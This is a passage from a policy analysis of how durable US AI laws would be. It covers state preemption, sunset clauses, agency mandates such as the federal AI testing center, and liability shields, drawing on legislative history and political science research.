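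Obernolte and Trahan want a framework that is "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". Developers would value that, and so would the public if the framework were good. Bullock concedes that early state rules can also become entrenched and do harm, which is a reasonable argument for acting before they spread. But Congress has shown that it can override a state when enough companies complain, and it has no comparable record of strengthening a weak federal standard that states may not exceed.

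As a middle course, Congress could copy the 1967 exception for car exhaust and let one state set stricter rules than the federal standard. Developers would face at most two sets of rules, and Congress could see how the stricter set worked. The statute would need to protect this exception firmly. California's right to set its own exhaust limits depends on waivers from a federal agency, and in June 2025 Congress cancelled several of them by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, although the Senate's parliamentarian had advised that the act did not apply.

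## Moratoria and expiry dates

Congress could also limit the damage from a bad ceiling by giving it an end date, as the June 2026 draft did with its three-year preemption. A provision that sets such a date is called a sunset clause, and the policy that applies if legislators don't renew the law is called the reversion point.

Congress has argued about end dates since its first year. In a 1789 debate on import duties, some members thought an end date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single chamber could block repeal. James Madison proposed an end date, and his proposal passed. Gersen (2007) recounts this debate in *Temporary Legislation* and argues that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in whether they end or continue if Congress does nothing. This difference matters because it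 is almost always easier to block a bill than to pass one.

### How the reversion point shapes a renewal

In the imaginary Senate used earlier, a bill needs 60 votes. Suppose a weak federal ceiling keeps AI policy at 45. If the ceiling is permanent, it is inside the gridlock interval, so nobody can change it. If it expires and state laws would then move policy to 65, senators have to choose between renewing the ceiling at 45 and letting policy move to 65. Only the 54 senators at 1 to 54 prefer renewal, six fewer than the bill needs. To win over the senator at 60, the ceiling's supporters must offer a policy of at least 56.

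The result changes if the lapse would bring a policy that few senators want.

| Policy after a lapse | Votes to renew the ceiling at 45 | Most lenient renewal that gets 60 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 54 | 56 |
| 80 | 62 | 41 |
| 90 | 67 | 31 |

In the last row, the ceiling's supporters could renew and weaken it at the same time. An expiry date therefore helps a law's opponents only if the senators in the middle would accept a lapse. The law's supporters have strong reason to persuade those senators that a lapse would be unacceptable.

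Expiry dates also bring back the attention that a law loses after it passes. Adler and Wilkerson (2013), in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation*, argue that expiring programs get priority on Congress's crowded agenda. Alexander Hamilton expected the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding to have a similar effect, because the party in opposition would alert the public at each renewal.

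Before it expires, though, a short-lived law gets less scrutiny than a permanent one. Gersen sees little reason to spend effort repealing a three-year law in its second year, when it will be easier to block its renewal in the third. Some temporary laws are repealed early anyway, such as the federal bankruptcy law of 1800, which Congress repealed two years before it was due to expire. When the end date is ten years away, interest groups behave at first as if the law were permanent.

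A temporary law should be worth less to its beneficiaries than a permanent one, so they should be willing to give up less for it. If a company discounts each future year by a factor *δ*, then *n* years of a law are worth 1 − *δ*<sup>*n*</sup> of the value of a permanent one. With *δ* at 0.9, three years of preemption are worth 27% of permanent preemption. But this assumes that Congress doesn't renew the law. If Congress renews it each time with probability *p*, and never revives it after a lapse, the share becomes (1 − *δ*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *pδ*<sup>*n*</sup>). A 50% chance of renewal raises the share to 43%, and a 90% chance raises it to 79%. A safety group that accepts preemption because it ends after three years may therefore be conceding nearly as much as if it had accepted permanent preemption.

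### When renewal becomes routine

About half the states passed laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s that made agencies expire unless legislators renewed them. According to the dissertation *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, legislatures rubber-stamped most extensions. Critics such as Kysar (2011) doubt that sunset clauses give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that this criticism is convincing for tax law but too broad as a general rule.

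Gersen gives examples of Congress both keeping temporary laws and letting them expire. Congress kept a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. It let the ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, and it let the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, expire after renewing it several times. Gersen concludes that neither renewal nor expiry is automatic, so the circumstances of each law matter.

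The Internet tax moratorium is the closest precedent for a temporary ban on state AI laws. In October 1998 Congress barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on Internet access for three years. *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) counts eight extensions, one for only 11 days, before Congress made the ban permanent in 2016. Congress put the last five extensions in spending bills. The ban lapsed from November 2003 to December 2004, when Congress renewed it retroactively.

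Congress also expanded the ban, extending it to a newer kind of broadband connection in 2004. Thirteen states that already taxed Internet access could keep doing so at first, but the 2007 renewal ended this exemption for any that had since repealed their taxes. By 2016 only seven states still taxed access, and the permanent law gave them until June 2020 to stop. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the ban could cost states and cities up to $6.5 billion a year. Most had never collected this money, so their programs didn't depend on it, while a lapse could have added a new tax to millions of monthly bills. The Senate approved the permanent ban 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser.

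The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were set to expire because Republicans had passed them through budget reconciliation, which discourages bills that add to deficits beyond the period the budget covers. Congress extended the cuts for two years in 2010, so at the end of 2012 taxes were about to rise for nearly all taxpayers. President Obama wanted to end the cuts only for people with high incomes. Republicans could not protect those people by blocking a bill, because their taxes would rise if Congress did nothing. On January 1, 2013, Congress made most of the cuts permanent but let the top income tax rate rise for individuals earning more than $400,000.

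From 1982, Congress banned offshore drilling in many areas through a clause in each year's spending law that stopped officials from using the money to lease much of the seabed for oil and gas. Gasoline passed $4 a gallon in the summer of 2008, and on July 14 President George W. Bush lifted a separate presidential ban, as the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf* describes. The Democrats who controlled Congress then left the clause out of a stopgap bill needed to keep the government open, and the congressional ban expired on September 30.

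The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, looked to "the next Congress and a new president" to restore the offshore drilling ban (NRDC, *Setback to Clean Energy Future Must be Reversed*, 2008). Democrats won larger majorities and the presidency that November, but in March 2009 Congress passed another spending law without the ban (Hagerty, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, 2010). A year later President Obama proposed opening more areas to drilling. The lapse didn't bring drilling at once, because officials still had to plan and hold lease sales, and other restrictions remained. That delay made it easier for legislators not to renew the ban.

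State bans on new nuclear plants had no end date. Many allowed new plants only once a permanent disposal site for used fuel existed, according to the Department of Energy. The United States still has no such site. In 2009 the nuclear industry tried and failed to overturn restrictions in six states (Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*). Four of the six have since repealed theirs: Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, West Virginia in 2022 and Illinois in 2026. Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* lists two more repeals, in Montana in 2021 and New Jersey in 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) attributes the recent repeals to rising demand for electricity and the need for low-carbon power. GAIN's *State Activites in Nuclear Overview December 1 2025* (2025) counted 12 states that still restricted new plants.

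### The cybersecurity information law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the narrow liability shield that the June AI draft would have extended, had a ten-year term and expired at the end of September 2025.

It had support from both parties. A House committee voted unanimously to renew it until 2035, and the Trump administration wanted a simple extension. But Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the responsible Senate committee, would not advance a long renewal without new limits on government pressure on social media companies. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul canceled a committee meeting expected to take up the renewal. Because the law had expired, he could hold up its renewal by not advancing it, whereas weakening a permanent law would have required both chambers and the president.

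Since then, Congress has alternately let the law lapse and renewed it for short periods, mostly by adding it to temporary spending bills. The latest renewal expires on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. The House version of the bill includes one, but the Senate version doesn't (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

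The lapses have done little visible harm, which may help explain why Paul could hold out. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of cybersecurity companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how much they share, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. The stalemate may end in January, because Democrats will take over the Senate and a different senator will lead the committee.

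| Law | What inaction would bring | Who would notice soon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet tax ban | Possible state and local taxes | Households and Internet providers | Permanent after eight extensions |
| 2001 and 2003 tax cuts | Higher income taxes | Nearly all income tax payers | Mostly permanent |
| Offshore drilling ban | Planning for new leases | Few people | Lapsed after 26 years |
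| Cybersecurity information law | Less legal protection | Companies' lawyers | Lapses and short renewals |
| State nuclear bans | The ban continues | Nobody | Six full repeals, decades later |

Having organized beneficiaries was not enough to secure a long renewal. Dozens of business groups backed the cybersecurity law, and environmental groups had defended the drilling ban for years. The two laws that became permanent were those whose lapse could have brought a cost that ordinary voters would soon see. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and all the federal laws that survived also had the advantage of fitting into bills Congress had to pass.

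### The day a three-year preemption ends

If Congress had enacted the June draft in early 2027, its preemption would have ended in early 2030. The displaced state laws would probably have come back into force without a new vote, as Louisiana's insolvency laws did when Congress repealed a federal bankruptcy act in 1878. The Supreme Court held in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that the federal act had only suspended those laws.

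Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, says a moratorium only pauses state authority, while preemption replaces state statutes with federal ones. The difference is smaller when a preemption clause expires, because the displaced statutes stay on the books and can be enforced again. Congress could still limit their effect after that, for example by permanently exempting any model trained during the three years. The fate of a state law passed while the clause is in force is less clear, so a cautious legislature could write one that takes effect only when the preemption ends.

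Even if a state law revives, the state may not be ready to enforce it. Officials may have moved to other work, and legislators may have put off updating definitions they could not use. Developers would have spent three years building their compliance systems around the federal rules, and could warn that dozens of different state rules were about to apply at once. In the imaginary Senate, they would try to convince senators in the middle that a lapse would move policy to 90 instead of 65.

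Governors, attorneys general and consumer groups would oppose a renewal. They would have an advantage that most opponents of the Internet tax ban lacked, because California, New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws before any federal preemption. But voters might not notice if those laws stayed suspended, and the companies could ask Congress to add the renewal to a spending or defense bill, so that a senator who opposed it would have to vote against funding the government or the military.

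According to Roll Call, the draft would also have ended the legal authority of CAISI, the federal office that was to license AI auditors, after the same three years. Companies could therefore offer to support renewing that authority if safety advocates agreed to renew the preemption. Congress seems more likely to keep renewing both for short periods than to let the preemption expire. If Congress instead made the federal safety rules permanent and let only the preemption expire, safety advocates could oppose renewal without putting those rules at risk.

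### Ten doublings in three years

Three years is a short time for a federal law to last, but AI capabilities can grow a lot in that time. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double ten times in three years, growing by a factor of about 1,000.

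The best public models can now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Ten doublings in three years would multiply that by 1,024, to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work by one person. A state law that Congress displaced at the start of those three years would apply to very different systems when it came back into force. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would have spanned 33 doublings at this rate.

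The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Developers may run short of chips, electricity or money, or a new law may slow them down. AI may also speed up AI research, in which case ten doublings would take less than three years. METR estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. At that pace, it would double about five times in three years and reach roughly 950 hours, or about half a working year.

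The measure may also become less informative, because it is hard to time skilled people on 14-year tasks. Success on software with checkable answers does not translate directly into success at running a company or building a weapon, and a model that fails half the time is unsuitable for many jobs. But even the slower estimate implies a 35-fold increase before Congress has to revisit the preemption. An earlier expiry date would help only if Congress used it to review the law instead of extending the law in a stopgap bill.

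### Halting data centers

Even a short lapse in a moratorium on building can have lasting effects. If the moratorium lapses for two months, a town may approve a data center that will stand for decades. The data center's owner and workers, and the town if it comes to rely on the taxes, would then have a reason to oppose another halt. By contrast, Congress can renew a clause preempting state laws after a two-month lapse, and little will have changed.

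On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77% of voters sided against the data centers. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that the people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills and data centers.

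Margins this wide make it risky for a local politician to propose lifting one of the bans soon. A developer has little reason to fight for one town when another will accept the project. That makes a local ban easier to keep than a national one, but the ban may only move the project elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, developers will have more to gain from asking state legislatures to override them, as tobacco companies did with local smoking rules. Opinion may also soften if developers start paying for their own power plants and grid connections, since many voters' objections are about cost.

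Some politicians want a halt only until permanent rules are ready. Before the election, Gina Hinojosa, now the governor-elect of Texas, urged the sitting governor to stop new data centers until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A temporary halt strengthens the side that wants restrictions while it lasts, because developers need legislators to finish the rules before they can build. If the halt has a fixed end date, the pressure on developers weakens as the date approaches, and they can wait for it to expire.

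### Pausing AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it.

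A six-month pause would be easy to end, because its supporters would have to win again to extend it, just as companies were preparing to resume. A statute modeled on the 2025 statement would be much harder to lift. Like the nuclear bans, it would continue until somebody met a condition, and scientists might disagree for decades about whether AI was safe enough. But if the law let a federal agency decide, a new president could appoint officials who found that the condition had been met, ending the ban without a vote in Congress.

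The nuclear bans also had the advantage of costing the industry little. By the time most states adopted them, American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors because of high costs and slower growth in demand. An AI pause would cost companies money from the first day, and they would campaign against it while they still had the staff and funds to do so. Developers in countries without a pause could keep working, which would give the companies another argument for lifting it. If the pause lasted many years, its opponents might weaken as investors and engineers moved to other industries.

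A pause that Congress had to renew every year would therefore be fragile, and a lapse could do lasting harm. Before Congress restored the ban, a company could train a new model and release its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Other people would then have copies that no later law could reliably recall.

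## Agency mandates

If a law pauses AI development until an agency finds it safe, the pause depends on who runs the agency and whether it can do the work. The same is true of any statute that relies on officials to write rules, license auditors or test models. An agency mandate combines a public body, a set of legal duties, and the money, staff and will to carry them out. Opponents can remove one of these and leave the others in place.

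| Method | What it usually removes | What it usually leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The body and its duties | Nothing | Medicare payment board, 2018 |
| Merger | The separate body | Most duties, in another agency | Interstate Commerce Commission, 1995 |
| Budget cut | Staff and work | Duties on paper | Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 |
| Vacancies | The ability to decide | Body, duties and budget | Federal Election Commission, 2019–20 |
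| Missed deadline | The timetable | The duty itself | Rear-visibility rule for cars, 2011 |
| Court ruling | One power or protection | Everything else | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2020 |

An agency can be powerless without any change in the law. The Medicare board never had a member, because neither President Obama nor President Trump nominated anyone. The six-seat Federal Election Commission needs four votes to open an investigation, and it had fewer than four members for most of the period between September 2019 and December 2020.

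A deadline in a statute also doesn't guarantee that an agency will act on time. In 2008 Congress gave the Department of Transportation three years to write a rule on rear visibility, to stop drivers from backing over children. The department finished the rule in 2014, after parents and safety groups had sued. A court can order a late agency to act, but only if somebody sues, and the lawsuit takes time.

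### How often agencies die

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) is the usual source for the belief that agencies almost never disappear. Kaufman compared the agencies inside federal executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 421 that existed in either year, only 27 had disappeared by 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a very different result. He used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in Lewis's later work.

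Most of the gap comes from how Kaufman sampled. He counted only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed in between, such as one that lasted from 1933 to 1945. Many of the 421 agencies he counted were new in the 1973 list and had no chance to disappear. About 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 were gone by 1973. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure.

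The two researchers' figures are also weak evidence of whether the government stopped doing anything. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappears along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. Usually another agency takes over the work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Some terminations even strengthen a policy. The Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four smaller narcotics agencies because the government wanted more enforcement.

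As with federal programs, changes of party control were among the main causes of agency termination. Lewis estimated that an agency's hazard rate, its chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then, was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The rate was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. It was highest when one party had full control at the agency's creation and the other had full control later, a combination that Lewis estimated more than tripled the rate (a 236% increase). A new House majority had no clear effect without a change of president.

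### Design and age

Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those that presidents or department heads had created. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) then tested other features that limit a president's control, using nearly the same data. The model estimates the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the median lifetime by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. The coefficient for statutory creation was 0.49, which multiplies the median lifetime by about 1.6. The table converts several other estimates in the same way.

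| Feature | Median lifetime, compared with a similar agency without it |
|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 times |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 1.5 times |
| Limits on how many leaders come from one party | 3.2 times |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 4.1 times |
| Regulates an industry | 2.6 times |
| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 times |

A commission on its own is a poor choice, but one with fixed terms and a limit on how many members can come from one party would last about two and a half times as long as an ordinary agency. These estimates are rough because only 23 agencies had party limits and the result for fixed terms was statistically weak.

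These features make some agencies harder to close, but Lewis argues that they also give Congress less reason to close them. Views change more sharply from one president to the next than from one median member of Congress to the next, so an agency that the president cannot easily steer should stay closer to what Congress wants. Fixed terms and party limits add little to the difficulty of closing an agency, but agencies that have them tend to last longer, which supports this explanation. However, Lewis did not measure what the agencies did, and assumed that those insulated from the president stayed closer to Congress.

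The Supreme Court has since weakened some of this protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it ruled that the president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. In May 2025 it let President Trump keep members of two labor boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. Fixed terms may therefore protect a new AI agency less than they protected the agencies in Lewis's sample.

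An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that between 1946 and 1997 the risk rose at first, peaked about five years after an agency began, and then fell. Scholars had previously thought that agencies were most vulnerable when new and became safer as they built alliances. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians wait before closing an agency because closure is expensive and hard to reverse, and because most of what they learn about an agency comes from its failures, which are rare. Agencies were also safer when the federal deficit was high. Closing one costs money at the start, for severance pay and for moving its work elsewhere, so a tight budget can protect an agency that politicians would like to close.

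The US government's AI testing center opened in November 2023. If it followed the average, it would be most at risk around November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

### Two ways to hollow out an agency

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and the following year stopped funding the office, which had cost about $22 million a year. Carpenter and Lewis report that the leadership presented this as a saving, but that many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care.

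The Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995, and Lewis's data list it as terminated. But Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so supporters need only an appropriation to reopen the office. They have tried several times to get one. A House committee approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law didn't include it.

An agency funded by annual appropriations loses its budget unless the legislature renews it each year. If the agency's supporters lose one of these votes, its staff will probably have found other jobs before the supporters can restore the funding.

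Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from this when it created the bureau in 2010. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not need an annual appropriation. Its director had a five-year term, and until the 2020 ruling the president could dismiss the director only for specific reasons.

In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The acting head, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most work and requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter. In April the bureau tried to lay off nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. Their union had already sued, and court orders delayed the layoffs. The bureau also dropped many of its pending cases against companies.

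Republicans in Congress wanted to cut off the bureau's funding through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids a filibuster. The Senate parliamentarian advised that eliminating the funding would break the rules, so in July they cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. The administration then argued that the bureau could not lawfully take money while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss, but a federal judge rejected that argument in December.

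Independent funding and a statute kept the bureau open but did not ensure that it did its work. Judges can order an agency to perform a specific duty, such as answering consumer complaints. They will seldom order it to take action against a company, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review a decision not to enforce. The bureau is still easier to revive than the Office of Technology Assessment, because a new president can appoint a different director and start hiring without asking Congress for a new law or an appropriation.

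### Three names in three years

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI. Two days later the administration announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Leading developers agreed to let it test their models, but no law required them to.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up under NIST's general powers and could keep it going. In June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI.

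Its leadership has changed even more often. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The center still had no permanent leader in November.

By then the center had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that in August members of Congress began asking why. The center did ask for public comments on November 24 on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But the draft gives advice on how to run tests and does not tell the public what the center found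 when it tested a model.

Control of the center has been moving toward the White House. In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think the center may gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president.

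It lacks money, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Britain set up its institute without a statute, so a government can do a good deal of AI testing without one.

### What a statute would change

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

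The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have gone much further, with $100 million a year and licensed auditors. It would also have moved the center out of NIST, which is not a regulator. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the auditors would have checked each large developer twice a year and whenever the center's director asked.

| | Center today | Science Committee bill | June draft |
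|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department's decision | Statute | Statute |
| Money per year | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | $20 million authorized | $100 million authorized |
| Main work | Voluntary testing and guidance | Testing and standards | Also licensing auditors and receiving incident reports |
| Who can close it | The administration | Congress | Congress, though the audit and reporting duties would expire after three years |

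A statute would do the most to keep the center open, because a hostile president could no longer close it by order. Lewis's results suggest that its annual risk of termination would fall by about half. A regulatory role might help further, since regulatory agencies in the sample were almost twice as likely as others to survive for fifty years (48% against 25%). Under Lewis's method, though, the present center would count as terminated if Congress renamed it, moved it and gave it new functions, even though its supporters would consider that a success.

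The center's funding would be much less secure. The Science Committee's bill would authorize $120 million over six years, only slightly more than the June draft offered for one year, and appropriators could still give the center $10 million or nothing.

The draft could instead have funded the agency through fees on developers or auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of public companies, collects fees from public companies, brokers and dealers. In 2025 House Republicans tried to merge it into the Securities and Exchange Commission through reconciliation, but the Senate parliamentarian advised that the merger would break the budget rules. With fees, an AI auditing agency could avoid being defunded by Congress, as the Office of Technology Assessment was, but its own leaders could still wind down its work.

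Neither proposal would do much to make an agency willing to act. The June draft, in language borrowed from an earlier Senate bill, would have the Commerce secretary appoint the center's director, so a secretary who wanted the center to do little could choose a director unlikely to act or leave the post empty. Representative Trahan's proposed Office of AI Security would face the same problem unless its statute limited the administration's control. A bipartisan board with fixed terms would be harder to capture in one election, but it might deadlock, as the Federal Election Commission has.

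The draft also left a gap in the center's powers. Bullock points out that the center could have penalized a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. The center might have tried to fill the gap with a regulation, but courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, so a developer would have had a good chance of defeating it. A clear enforcement power in the statute would be safer.

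Drafters can protect an agency's work in more modest ways. They could give the agency a legal right to test models before release, so that it does not need developers' permission. They could also require it to send each report to Congress and publish an unclassified version by a fixed date. A director could still miss the date, but members of Congress would know what was missing and could point to a broken legal duty.

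In the European Union, the duty to supervise general-purpose AI models is more secure than the office that carries it out. The European Commission created its AI Office by its own decision in early 2024 and could reorganize it the same way. But the AI Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, so it would still have to supervise them if it closed the office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission has wide discretion over when to open a case, so the AI Office could become unwilling to act, much as the American consumer bureau did.

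### Is a weak agency better than none?

Bullock argues for building federal expertise early, partly because AI could create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. An agency that Congress set up only after those problems appeared would have to learn its work during the emergency.

The Food and Drug Administration's response to a poisoning in 1937 supports this. A company dissolved a new drug in a toxic liquid, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The agency could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied it contained alcohol. But the agency already had inspectors across the country, and they tracked down most of the remaining supply. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and it had an experienced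 agency to enforce the law.

The Interstate Commerce Commission is a less encouraging precedent. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate railroads, and the courts soon limited its powers. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who was about to become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek its abolition. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected it to become friendlier to the railroads as it aged.

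Congress strengthened the commission but did not give it effective power to set maximum rates until 1906. In later decades, the commission often protected railroads and trucking companies from competition. A weak AI agency could also become useful after a long delay, but nineteen years of nominal supervision would be much more dangerous for AI than for freight rates.

An AI testing agency may be easy to capture. It needs specialists whom the companies can pay far more, and for now it needs the companies' permission to test their models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may want competent testing, or it may prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

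But the center's recent troubles have come mainly from the administration, which controls its leadership and budget. A group that worries only about industry capture might choose a design that gives the president more control, and make this problem worse.

Olney's other point, that a weak agency can take the place of a strong one, is harder to test because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the weak one. The danger is greatest when the bill that creates the agency also blocks other kinds of regulation, as the June draft would have done through preemption. The Science Committee's bill, which deals with the center separately, would create a small agency with few powers, but the states could keep regulating while the agency learned to do the work.

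## Liability shields

People injured by an AI developer's products can usually sue even if no agency supervises the developer. Under ordinary negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care has to pay for the resulting harm, and no official has to act first. A liability shield removes or limits the right to sue. It may be the hardest of the four kinds of provision to reverse, because lawsuits produce much of the evidence that could persuade legislators to repeal it.

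### Why shields are hard to remove

A few companies come to depend on a shield, while the people it harms are those who will be injured in the future. They don't yet know they will be injured, so they don't hire a lobbyist or testify at a hearing. Trial lawyers represent their interests to some extent, because lawyers also lose clients under a shield.

A shield also keeps evidence hidden. In an American lawsuit, the injured person can usually demand the company's internal documents only if the case survives an early request to dismiss it. If the shield covers the claim, the judge dismisses the case before the injured person can get those documents. An exception for reckless companies helps less than it seems to, because the injured person has to point to facts that suggest recklessness, and those facts are often in the documents.

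Three young women sued the advertising website Backpage because traffickers had used it to sell them for sex when they were children. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what users post. The next year a Senate subcommittee, which had obtained Backpage's records by subpoena, reported that the company had deleted words suggesting that a child was for sale and then published the ads. A website that helps create illegal content can lose its protection, so this evidence might have let the lawsuit proceed.

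### Repeal usually works only forward

Repealing a liability shield may not help people injured before the repeal. Barbara Landgraf left her job at a Texas factory in 1986 after a co-worker sexually harassed her. A court agreed that the harassment had happened, but federal law did not allow damages for it. Congress amended the law to allow them in 1991, while her appeal was pending. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that the change did not apply to her case.

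Under *Landgraf*, a judge first asks whether Congress clearly said a new law covers earlier events. If it did not, the judge asks whether applying the law to those events would take away rights people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If it would, courts presume the law covers only later events. Applying the repeal of a shield to earlier events would increase liability for past conduct, so repeal normally helps only people injured by what companies do after it.

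Congress can override this presumption by saying so, as it did when it narrowed Section 230 in 2018. But companies can argue that liability for conduct that was lawful at the time violates due process. Congress also cannot reopen final judgments, as the Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995).

The date of the conduct matters a great deal for AI, because a developer may release a model years before it injures anyone. Suppose Congress repeals a shield in 2035, but only for conduct after the repeal. If a developer released a model in 2032 without enough testing and it injures someone in 2037, the developer can argue that the shield still applies because the careless release came before the repeal.

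Waiting for repeal is also expensive when the harm is growing. If a shield leaves $10 million of injuries uncompensated in its first year, and that annual amount grows by 50% a year, the total is about $490 million after eight years and more than double that, about $1.13 billion, after ten.

New York quickly repealed a liability shield that had identifiable victims. In April 2020 the state budget gave nursing homes and hospitals broad legal immunity during the pandemic. Families of residents who had died campaigned against it, and the state repealed it a year later. In 2022 a state appeals court ruled that the repeal did not apply to earlier cases.

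Legislators can also apply a new shield to past injuries. In 2005 Congress required courts to dismiss many pending lawsuits against gun makers. New York City had filed one in 2000, and a federal appeals court ordered its dismissal in 2008.

### Four older shields

| Law | Protection | What it requires in return | Attempts to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
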